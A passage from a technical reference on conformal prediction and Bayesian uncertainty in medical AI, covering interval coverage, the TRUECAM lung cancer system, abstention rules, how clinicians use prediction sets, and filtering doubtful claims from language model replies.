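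Some distribution shifts change the coverage of conformal intervals but not of Bayesian ones. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm for day images and 4 mm for night images, and the Bayesian model has learned this difference. Its probabilities are conditional on the image, so its intervals keep 90% coverage however many images the laboratory scans at night. A conformal interval with one width for all images loses coverage as the share of night images grows, unless the laboratory reweights its calibration data.

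*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) recommends reporting both the Bayesian and conformal intervals and treating a large difference between them as a sign that the model is wrong. In the second row of the table, for example, the conformal interval would be about ±6.6 mm, twice as wide as the Bayesian one.

### The posterior predictive density as a score

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to let the Bayesian model score the candidate answers and let the calibration data set the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates use the negative of the posterior predictive density as the nonconformity score:

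$$s(x,y) = -p(y \mid x, D)$$

The prediction set then contains every answer whose density is above a calibrated cut-off. For the tissue classifier, this gives the same sets as the plain score, which is one minus the label's probability, when the probabilities are averaged over the posterior.

For numerical outputs, the density score can split the prediction set into separate intervals. Suppose half of the posterior samples predict a diameter of 6 mm and the other half 14 mm, each with an error of 1 mm. An interval centered on the average prediction of 10 mm must be 10.6 mm long to reach 90% coverage, and it consists largely of implausible values. The density score gives two intervals, around 6 and 14 mm, with a total length of 6.6 mm.

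Deliu and Liseo describe a theorem by Peter Hoff on when such sets are the best available. It compares all methods whose coverage is at least as high under every distribution that the model allows. Among these, the density score gives the smallest expected set size, averaged over the prior. The theorem has two main conditions:

1. The method is full conformal prediction, and it scores each example with a model fitted to all the others.
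2. The model allows so many distributions that no function of the unordered data, except a constant, has the same average under all of them. This holds, for example, if the model allows every distribution that has a density.

The smallest set containing 90% of the probability consists of the values where the density is highest. If the prior is wrong, conformal prediction's coverage guarantee still holds, but another method may give smaller sets.

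As with the plain score, minimizing the average set size can leave hard cases with too little coverage. Suppose half of the images are sharp, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, half are blurred, with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and the model estimates both correctly. A single density cut-off gives intervals 4.3 mm long with 97% coverage for sharp images, and 11.0 mm long with 83% coverage for blurred ones. For 90% coverage of each kind, the intervals would have to be 3.3 mm and 13.2 mm long. The density score therefore shortens the average interval by about 7% by shifting misses to patients with blurred images.

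### Reweighting posterior samples

Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate answer, which seems hopeless for a Bayesian model that takes minutes or hours to sample. Fong and Holmes avoid the refitting. By Bayes' rule, adding a candidate answer y for the new input multiplies the posterior by the likelihood of y. Instead of drawing new samples, one can therefore reweight the existing samples $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$:

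$$w_t = \frac{p(y \mid x_{n+1}, \theta_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} p(y \mid x_{n+1}, \theta_s)}, \qquad \text{density of example } i \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_t)$$

The candidate enters the set if its own density is high enough compared with those of the n observed examples.

In the earlier example of three cancer patients, the posterior odds of model A against model B were 64 to 1, so a typical set of 65 samples contains 64 copies of A and one of B. To test "no cancer" for the next patient, the method gives each copy of A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8, then divides each weight by their total, 13.6. B's share rises from 1/65 to 1/17, the same value that recalculating the posterior would give.

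Fong and Holmes tested the method on a regression using data from 442 diabetes patients. Drawing 8,000 posterior samples took about 22 seconds, and computing the conformal intervals for 133 test patients took another 0.7 seconds. They estimated that retuning an ordinary regression for every candidate value would have taken 17 minutes. The table gives results from three of their experiments, all with a target coverage of 80%.

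| Test | Bayesian coverage | Conformal coverage | Bayesian size | Conformal size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes, reasonable prior | 81% | 81% | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| Diabetes, prior that favours very little noise | 56% | 81% | 1.14 | 1.87 |
| Simulated groups, noisiest group | 52% | 81% | 3.61 | 7.27 |
| Simulated groups, least noisy group | 100% | 84% | 3.57 | 1.23 |
| Breast tumours, benign or malignant | 99% | 81% | 1.06 labels | 0.81 labels |

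Fong and Holmes found that conformal calibration had almost no downside when the Bayesian model's prior was reasonable, and that it corrected the coverage when the prior was bad. Their simulated data had five groups with different amounts of noise, but the model assumed the same amount in all of them. Overall Bayesian coverage was 83%, which would have hidden the errors within individual groups. They calibrated each group separately while still fitting one model to all the groups, so that estimates for small groups could use information from the others.

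The breast tumour result looks like an improvement only if the goal is to match the 80% coverage target. An average of 0.81 labels per tumour means at least 19% of the sets were empty. The Bayesian sets contained the correct label 99% of the time and averaged barely more than one label, and no clinic would gain from discarding correct labels to lower coverage to 80%.

Reweighting works poorly if the candidate answer is so surprising that a few samples receive nearly all the weight. Fong and Holmes found stable weights in their experiments, which used small regression models. Hoff's theorem requires a leave-one-out score. Computing it also involves dividing each weight by the likelihood of the omitted example, which makes the weights less stable. Deliu and Liseo report that the two versions of the score give identical sets for a simple normal model, but show that this is not true in general.

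Good posterior samples are already hard to obtain for a large neural network, so the practical choice is split conformal prediction with the averaged probabilities.

### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, work in the opposite direction and derive conformal prediction from a Bayesian argument. Bayesian quadrature estimates an integral by treating the function as unknown and updating beliefs about it from a few observed values. Here the integral is the expected loss on new cases at a given threshold. The loss might be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, or it might be the share of a tumour that a computer-drawn outline leaves out. The derivation has five steps:

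1. Compute the loss of each of the n calibration examples and sort them. Let B be the largest possible loss.
2. The expected loss equals the area under the quantile function K(t), where K(0.9), for example, is the loss that 90% of cases do not exceed.
3. The sorted losses are the values of K at n unknown positions between 0 and 1. K never decreases, so between two neighbouring positions it is at most the larger of the two losses. Beyond the last position it is at most B.
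4. The area is therefore at most the sum of the sorted losses, each multiplied by the gap before its position, plus B multiplied by the final gap.
5. If the examples are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the positions are n uniform random numbers. The distribution of the gaps between them is then known, whatever the model and the data. Statisticians call it a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1.

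The upper bound on the expected loss is thus a random quantity with a known distribution:

$$L^+ = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} U_i\,\ell_{(i)}, \qquad \ell_{(n+1)} = B$$

Suppose a program that outlines tumours misses fractions of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 of the tumour in four calibration images, and B is 1. If a random draw gives gaps of 0.30, 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, then L⁺ is 0.025 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.235. If another draw gives gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, L⁺ is 0.45. Repeating the draw thousands of times gives the distribution of L⁺. Each gap is 1/5 on average, so the mean of L⁺ is (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1)/5 = 0.28.

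Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from misses to other losses, chooses the threshold so that the mean of L⁺ is at most α. Snell and Griffiths instead choose the threshold so that L⁺ itself is at most α with a given probability, such as 95%.

If the loss only counts misses, this reproduces results from earlier in this reference. With 19 tissue images and the 18th smallest score as the threshold, L⁺ is the sum of two gaps. Its mean is 0.1, the target miss rate, but the probability that it is at most 0.1 is only 58%. Using the largest score as the threshold raises that probability to only 86%, and reaching 95% requires at least 29 images. A tolerance region gives the same numbers, so what is new here mainly concerns losses with intermediate values.

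Snell and Griffiths present the result as valid for any prior consistent with the calibration data, which seems too strong. The distribution of the gaps is exact before the losses are observed, but they continue to use it afterwards. Someone who already knew a lot about the loss distribution could estimate the losses' positions from their observed values, and would then no longer use the same distribution for the gaps.

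Two tests each compared the methods on 10,000 random calibration sets and allowed at most 5% of the sets to lead to a loss above the target. The first test used simulated losses, with 10 examples in each set. The second used sets of 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, where one photograph can show many kinds of object, and the loss was the share of objects that the prediction set left out.

| Test | Method | Share of calibration sets above the target loss | Labels per photograph |
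| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | Conformal risk control | 20.9% | |
| Simulated | Snell and Griffiths | 0.1% | |
| Photographs | Conformal risk control | 43.8% | 2.93 |
| Photographs | Snell and Griffiths | 5.1% | 3.04 |
| Photographs | Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0.0% | 3.57 |

Conformal risk control met its guarantee in the simulation, with an average loss of 0.34 against a target of 0.4. But for a user who calibrates only once, the failure rate of 20.9% or 43.8% matters more. On the photographs, Snell and Griffiths's method lowered the failure rate to almost exactly the permitted 5% with only 4% more labels. The older risk-controlling method, which they ran with a conservative general-purpose inequality, needed 22% more. In the simulation, their method was also far too conservative, reducing the average loss to 0.18, because the worst possible loss B has a large weight with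 only 10 examples.

The method still assumes that deployment data come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it offers no protection in the case described in the last row of the table at the start of this section.

### TRUECAM

TRUECAM is a system for lung cancer that combines an approximate Gaussian process with conformal prediction and adds a filter for unsuitable slides. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, published it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. It distinguishes adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma on whole slides, which it divides into hundreds or thousands of small tiles. It has three parts:

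1. A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), the distance-aware network described earlier, classifies each tile. The system rejects slides whose tiles give too little confidence or too much uncertainty.
2. A clustering step removes ambiguous tiles. Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters by their SNGP features. Adenocarcinoma dominated one cluster and squamous carcinoma another, while the third was mixed. They discarded the mixed cluster, which held two-thirds of the tiles, and retrained the network.
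3. Split conformal prediction, with the plain score, turns each patient's average probabilities into a prediction set. If the set contains both cancers, the system abstains.

The main experiment used 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one per patient. Zhang and colleagues trained on 65% of the patients and used 15% for validation, 100 patients for calibration and 89 for testing. They repeated this with 20 trained models, randomly dividing the calibration and test patients 500 times for each model.

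Without conformal prediction, an ordinary Inception-v3 network was 84.3% accurate, a dropout version was about the same, and SNGP reached 87.5%. Removing the ambiguous tiles raised accuracy by a further 2.8%. Removing the same number of tiles at random lowered it, so the gain came from the choice of tiles. On two example slides, a pathologist who had not seen the model's output found that the discarded tiles showed inflamed normal lung, connective tissue or dead tissue, none of which helps distinguish the two cancers.

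The table shows what happened to the 89 test patients at 95% coverage.

| | Correct single label | Abstained | Wrong single label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 75 | 0 | 14 |
| TRUECAM | About 70 | About 15 | Under 4 |

TRUECAM avoided about ten errors and gave about five fewer correct answers. Most of the drop in errors comes from conformal prediction, which would limit the errors of any model in the same way. The ordinary and dropout networks also reached their coverage targets when Zhang and colleagues added conformal prediction to them, but abstained more often. The better model therefore mainly reduces the number of cases a pathologist has to take over.

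Those cases become common at stricter targets. At 99% coverage, SNGP without tile removal gave a correct single label to seven more patients than dropout, an increase of 23.4%. That implies about 37 of the 89 patients received one, so the system abstained on more than half. With 100 calibration patients, the 99% threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single unusual patient can determine it.

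Zhang and colleagues also tried TRUECAM with foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many kinds of tissue. Two of these, UNI and CONCH, were about 93% and 92% accurate on their own. SNGP and tile removal cut their errors by 10% and 8%, which lowered each error rate by less than one percentage point. A third, TITAN, made errors on fewer than 5% of patients in another collection, so conformal prediction with a 95% target returned empty sets for some patients, the same unhelpful correction as in the breast tumour experiment.

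### What the filter does to the guarantee

Zhang and colleagues tested the rejection of unsuitable slides by mixing the lung cancer slides with an equal number of slides of normal tissue from beside lung tumours. Neither label is correct for a normal slide, so coverage without a filter was 47.7%, about half the 95% target. A filter that caught 98% of the normal slides raised coverage to 93.1%, but it also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. The normal slides it missed made up about 2% of the accepted slides, enough to explain the remaining shortfall.

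With Inception-v3, a score based on the tiles' class probabilities detected normal slides better than the Gaussian process's variance did (AUROC 0.960 against 0.910). The variance did better with UNI (0.983 against 0.967) and CONCH (0.993 against 0.854). The study's preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), used cancers of other organs as the unsuitable slides instead of normal tissue, and catching 99% of those slides meant rejecting 39% of the lung cancers.

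The conformal guarantee still holds after filtering if the laboratory fixes the filter in advance and applies it to both calibration and new slides, because the accepted calibration slides and accepted new slides are still exchangeable. But the guarantee covers only accepted slides. If the filter rejects 131 of 1,000 lung cancers, the 95% refers to the other 869, of which about 43 will get a set without the right diagnosis. Filtering only the calibration slides would make the threshold too low, as in the earlier example of keeping only images on which two pathologists agreed.

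Removing ambiguous tiles is harmless in this respect because Zhang and colleagues chose the clusters on training and validation data and treated every slide the same way, which makes the step part of the score. The rejection threshold is more doubtful because they examined it on the same patients they used for calibration and testing. They acknowledge that a threshold chosen this way may not perform as well in deployment.

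They also argue that SNGP and tile removal create the conditions conformal prediction needs, but a shift the filter misses, such as one from a new scanner, could still lower coverage.

TRUECAM uses conformal risk control to handle unsuitable slides that pass the filter. It enlarges the prediction sets until average coverage reaches 95% on a calibration sample that includes such slides. In the experiments, this kept coverage close to the target as the share of normal slides grew, but the sets became larger. The method needs calibration examples of the unsuitable slides that will appear in deployment. Larger sets for cancer patients can also raise average coverage without helping a patient whose normal tissue the system has labelled as cancer.

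### Tests at other institutions

Zhang and colleagues applied the Inception-v3 models trained on TCGA to 416 patients from a second American collection, CPTAC. SNGP was 7.2% more accurate than the ordinary network on CPTAC, a larger advantage than on TCGA, and removing ambiguous tiles added another 8.1%. Rejecting the slides that looked least like the training data improved accuracy further. Coverage was also good, but Zhang and colleagues had recalibrated the conformal threshold on 100 of the CPTAC patients before testing on the other 316, so the result does not show that a threshold from one collection is valid in another.

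The third collection contained 3,123 slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data. TRUECAM improved the Inception-v3 model while using 38% fewer tiles, and it improved the foundation models in 15 of 16 comparisons. These results are for balanced accuracy and a related score, so they are evidence about classification, not coverage.

The study also compared accuracy across racial groups. The largest difference between groups was 38% smaller on TCGA and 78% smaller on CPTAC with SNGP and tile removal than with the ordinary network. One of the three TCGA groups consisted of patients with no recorded race, which makes that comparison hard to interpret. The fairness analysis of the prediction sets compared their average size, which can be equal in two groups even if coverage is not.

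All the data were retrospective. Zhang and colleagues did not test how pathologists would handle the rejected slides and abstentions, or whether patients would benefit.

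## Abstaining and referring cases to people

A model abstains when it gives no answer for a case and leaves the decision to a person or another test. Two numbers describe a system that abstains. The answer rate is the share of cases it answers, and the selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{selective error} = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{answered and wrong})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{answered})}$$

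Research on selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain, often calls the answer rate "coverage", which is a different quantity from the coverage of a prediction set.

A simple rule, used by TRUECAM, is to answer when the prediction set contains one label and abstain when it contains several. The coverage target does not limit this rule's selective error, which is the error rate among answered cases. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images as benign or cancer, and 95 of the prediction sets contain the true label. Sixty sets contain both labels, so they cannot miss. All five misses are therefore among the 40 single-label sets, and 12.5% of the answers are wrong. If 95 sets had contained both labels, all five answers could have been wrong at the same coverage.

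### The dispute over single-label sets

Mehrtens and colleagues argued in 2025 that conformal sets should not be used for selective classification. They criticise several studies, including Olsson and colleagues' study of prostate biopsies, for keeping only the single-label sets to raise accuracy. On photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, single-label sets did contain the right label more often than the target required. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's confidence, which is usually higher on easy images, and a plain confidence threshold would exploit that equally well.

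With two classes and the plain score, conformal prediction and selective classification use the same rule. If the conformal threshold is 0.72, an image gets a single label exactly when the network's confidence exceeds 0.72. The methods differ only in whether the threshold is set to limit misses among all cases, as in conformal prediction, or errors among the answered cases, as in selective classification.

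With the conformal choice at 95% coverage, on average at most five patients in 100 get a wrong single label, whatever the answer rate. A hospital that counts harmed patients may care more about this number than about the selective error. When there are more than two classes, the set also gives some information about the cases the system does not answer. For example, {benign, cancer} rules out normal tissue. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer patients, recommends closer monitoring or further tests when the set is ambiguous.

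Mehrtens and colleagues are right that nobody should present 95% coverage as 95% accuracy. But a system can use prediction sets and still control errors among the cases it answers. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to set the size of their prediction sets, and it measures risk only on the accepted cases.

### Choosing a threshold that limits the selective error

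Learn-then-test is a method that limits the selective error directly. It works with any measure of confidence, such as the top softmax probability, the average over an ensemble, or a low posterior variance. The user chooses the largest acceptable selective error, α, and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. For this problem, one version of the procedure is:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
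2. For each threshold, count the m calibration cases it would answer and the e wrong answers among them. Compute the p-value, which is the probability that a binomial variable with m trials and success probability α is at most e.
3. Test the thresholds in order, continuing as long as the p-value is at most δ. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on every case.

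The table shows an invented example with 1,000 calibration images, α = 5% and δ = 10%.

| Confidence required | Answered | Wrong | Observed selective error | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 0.007 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 16 | 3.2% | 0.034 |
| 0.85 | 600 | 21 | 3.5% | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 780 | 38 | 4.9% | not tested |

The laboratory uses a threshold of 0.85 and answers about 60% of cases. At 0.80 the observed error is still below 5%, but a true error rate of 5% would produce that few mistakes by chance about 13% of the time.

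The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold has a true selective error of at most α. A threshold is unsafe if its true selective error exceeds α. Because the method tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure, it can choose an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof requires independent calibration cases from the same source as the new ones, but it does not require the selective error to fall as the threshold rises.

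Even with no errors, a threshold passes only if $(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta$. For δ = 10%, this requires at least 45 answered calibration cases for an error limit of 5% and 230 for a limit of 1%. This constraint affected Mehrtens and colleagues' results on tissue images. With 1,000 calibration images, rejecting more than about 40% of cases did not raise the accuracy they could guarantee, because too few answered cases remained. With 10,000 images, they could guarantee higher accuracy.

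The shortage is worse for rare but serious errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three kinds of medical imaging. It certified an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 images and for ISIC, a collection of skin images. It could not certify 1% in any of the three, because there were too few severe cases to do so even if the system had made no errors on them.

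### Expected risk and high-probability control

If 1,000 laboratories each calibrated with learn-then-test at the levels above, at most about 100 would end up with a selective error over 5%. Conformal risk control, described in the previous section, instead limits the average loss over all the laboratories. For losses between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the threshold θ rises, it uses the smallest θ for which

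$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+1\right)\le\alpha$$

The added 1 is the worst possible loss on the new case. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. Limiting wrong answers to 3% of all cases then allows at most 29 wrong answers on the 1,000 calibration images, so the laboratory could use the threshold of 0.80.

Risk-controlling prediction sets use an upper confidence bound on the risk. Hulsman shows that when the loss only records whether a set misses the true value, these sets are the tolerance regions described earlier. The method requires a loss that never increases as the sets grow, whereas learn-then-test works for any loss.

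The selective error does not always fall as the threshold rises. If 100 answers include four errors and a stricter threshold keeps 50 of them, including three of the errors, the selective error rises from 4% to 6%. Ordinary conformal risk control can fail badly in such cases. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved that the expected risk stays close to the target if the choice of threshold is stable, meaning that it depends little on any single calibration case.

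The rule he studied picks the loosest threshold with an observed selective error of at most α. In the table this is 0.75, which lets the model answer 78% of cases instead of 60%. On average, the share of all cases answered wrongly is at most α times the share answered, plus β, where β measures the instability. One can estimate β by resampling the calibration data and lower the target accordingly, but the estimate has no guarantee.

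Angelopoulos compared the methods on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration photographs, a target accuracy of 90% and 100 random resamplings. The estimated β was 0.006. Average accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn-then-test, with δ = 10%, was much more conservative, and its results varied more between calibration sets.

High-probability control is more useful to a hospital that calibrates only once, for the reason Kladny and colleagues gave about coverage. But it does not limit how high the error rate can be when a calibration fails to meet its target. By the argument Hulsman uses for tolerance regions, a 5% limit that holds with 90% probability guarantees only an average error of at most 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.005 = 14.5%, because every answer could be wrong in the remaining 10% of calibrations.

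*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) covers losses that measure the size of an error, such as the squared error of a predicted health outcome. It distinguishes limiting the total error of the predictions a hospital uses from limiting their average error. A hospital could meet a limit on the total by using very few predictions, even if those were poor.

### How people use prediction sets

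With a prediction set, a person makes the final choice, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the set gives no guidance on how to choose. It doesn't show how plausible each label is. A calibrated probability can be weighed against how harmful each error would be. In the earlier example, where a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, repeating the biopsy is worthwhile once the probability of cancer exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At the earlier cut-off of 0.28, an image with a 20% probability of cancer and 70% of normal would get the set {normal}, which omits cancer even though its probability is high enough to justify repeating the biopsy.

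In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether sets help in practice, using a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid members of the public. On each of three tasks, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets with the same coverage as the three labels. The table gives the gain in accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation between people.

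| Task | Possible labels | Sets compared with no help | Sets compared with three labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but sets did not consistently make people faster. People did best when the set had only one label. They identified 59.1% of emotions correctly with sets averaging 2.49 labels and 56.9% with sets averaging 2.77.

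The model's top answer alone was right on 67.2% of the emotion examples, so people with sets did worse than the model. They also did worse on the names task, and did better only on the photographs. The trial therefore shows that sets help people, but it doesn't show that adding a person improves on the model's accuracy. It also had no group that saw only the top label.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. Its 600 participants each labeled 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the 16 were altered with heavy blur, snow or frost. Participants saw either no predictions, the top label with its softmax probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set.

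| Photographs | No help | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Altered and hard, about 30 labels per set | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Altered and hard, about 91 labels per set | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On altered photographs that the model found easy, people were 90% accurate when shown the top label and 80% accurate when shown the sets. Sets were most useful on hard photographs, where the top label misled people. But where sets averaged 91 labels, people did as well without help. These results probably overstate how useful the sets are, because the sets had 90% coverage on the hard altered photographs in the experiment, while Zhang and colleagues usually saw about 80% on altered images.

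Experts may also find some of the classes in a prediction set implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included others that the experts considered unlikely.

### Unequal benefits

An earlier section described separate thresholds that give every group the same coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether using them also makes people's decisions fairer. They recruited 600 people for three tasks, with 50 people in each condition. For each group of examples, they calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. The table shows the ratio of the largest figure to the smallest, so 1 means every group benefited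 equally.

| Task | One threshold for everyone | Separate threshold for each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalizing coverage across groups made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. To raise coverage for a group that is hard for the model to classify, the method has to enlarge that group's sets, and larger sets help people less. In the photograph task, separate thresholds increased the largest difference in average set size between age groups from 0.75 labels to 3.16. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 9% lower than without help, although that estimate was not statistically significant.

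Cresswell and Kumar's team recommend equalising set sizes instead. This is a hard choice for a hospital, because smaller sets for the difficult group would omit the true diagnosis more often. The participants were members of the public, and a pathologist who can order another stain may benefit more from a large set than someone who has to pick one label immediately.

### What happens after the model abstains

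Simulations of abstention usually assume that when a model abstains, the person decides as if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, clinicians saw either all the model's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

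The table covers decisions where the model's prediction was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers also withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was not designed to compare these groups.

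The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. Jabbour and colleagues also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to use an uncertainty score, which would let some wrong predictions through. The tissue classifier would face the same problem if pathologists took "no answer" to mean "probably not cancer". A hospital should therefore measure its pathologists' accuracy on referred cases instead of assuming it equals their usual accuracy.

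### Use in practice and what regulators ask

On election night in 2020, *The Washington Post* used conformal prediction to publish ranges for the votes still to be counted in the American presidential race. Its model learned from counties that had already reported, which can differ from those that report later, so exchangeability is doubtful. Readers can soon check the ranges against the true totals.

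The medical evidence in this reference, including Olsson and colleagues' prostate study and TRUECAM, comes mostly from stored data. In radiotherapy planning, software outlines organs and tumours automatically. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes maps that show where these outlines are uncertain. The maps highlighted areas that the software had marked by mistake, as well as the edges of structures. A threshold based on the maps reduced these mistakes for all three structures tested. The method has not been validated in clinical practice, and it cannot be applied directly to commercial systems because it needs the network's softmax outputs.

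Regulators have asked for evidence about a model's users as well as the model itself. In 2021, the United States Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle emphasizes how the human and the AI perform together rather than how the model performs alone. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. It also requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither document prescribes a coverage rate or a method for calculating uncertainty. A manufacturer that advertises 95% prediction sets would still need to show how often clinicians reach the right decision with them.

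## Uncertainty in generated text

A conformal classifier tests every label on a fixed list, but nobody can list every text that a language model might write. If a model describes a biopsy in a paragraph instead of choosing among three labels, many differently worded paragraphs would be correct, and a single paragraph can mix four true statements with a false one. It is therefore unclear what it means for a prediction set to contain "the true answer", so researchers have defined several other targets.

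### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, start from the observation that a vaguer statement works like a larger prediction set. "The tissue is abnormal" is true of both benign growths and cancer, so it corresponds to the set {benign, cancer}. A reply that makes no claims is compatible with every diagnosis, like a set of all three labels. One can therefore make a reply safer by deleting claims from it. Their method, conformal factuality, calibrates how many to delete:

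1. Split each of n calibration replies into separate claims, and check whether each claim is true.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, such as the number of other sampled replies that also contain it.
3. For each calibration reply, record the highest score of any false claim, or minus infinity if all its claims are true.
4. Take the k-th smallest of these n numbers as the threshold, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before. In a new reply, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

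If the new reply is exchangeable with the calibration replies, its own highest false score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. In that case the filter removes every false claim, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose 19 calibration replies give thresholds of 0.58 for an 80% target, 0.80 for 90% and 0.98 for 95%. The table applies them to a reply with five claims.

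| Claim | Score | True? | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sample is prostate tissue | 0.97 | Yes | kept | kept | removed |
| It contains inflamed areas | 0.91 | Yes | kept | kept | removed |
| It shows no cancer | 0.84 | Yes | kept | kept | removed |
| The patient has had radiotherapy | 0.62 | No | kept | removed | removed |
| The sample is 12 mm long | 0.55 | Yes | removed | removed | removed |

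At the 80% target, the filter leaves the false claim in this reply, which the guarantee permits for up to 20% of replies. At 90%, the filter removes the false claim but also a true one. At 95%, it removes every claim, and the empty reply counts as a success because it contains no false claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, then a leading model, with 50 prompts from each of three collections, and checked the claims by hand. For short biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of replies without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, where each step counted as a claim, removing a tenth of them raised it by a similar amount.

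### How much text survives

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied conformal factuality to a current model, GPT-6 Luna, working as a search agent. The agent retrieves passages from Wikipedia, decides whether to search again, and writes an answer after at most three searches. A claim counts as true if the retrieved evidence supports it. The table gives results for 60 questions from each of three collections: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages; Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries; and TriviaQA.

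| Questions | Target | Replies not empty | Claims kept | Fully supported, among non-empty replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
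| | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions at the 95% target, 83% of replies were empty and about 15% were non-empty and fully supported, so coverage was about 98%. Among non-empty replies, only 89% were fully supported. Coverage again differs from selective error, here because empty replies count as covered, just as prediction sets that contain every label do.

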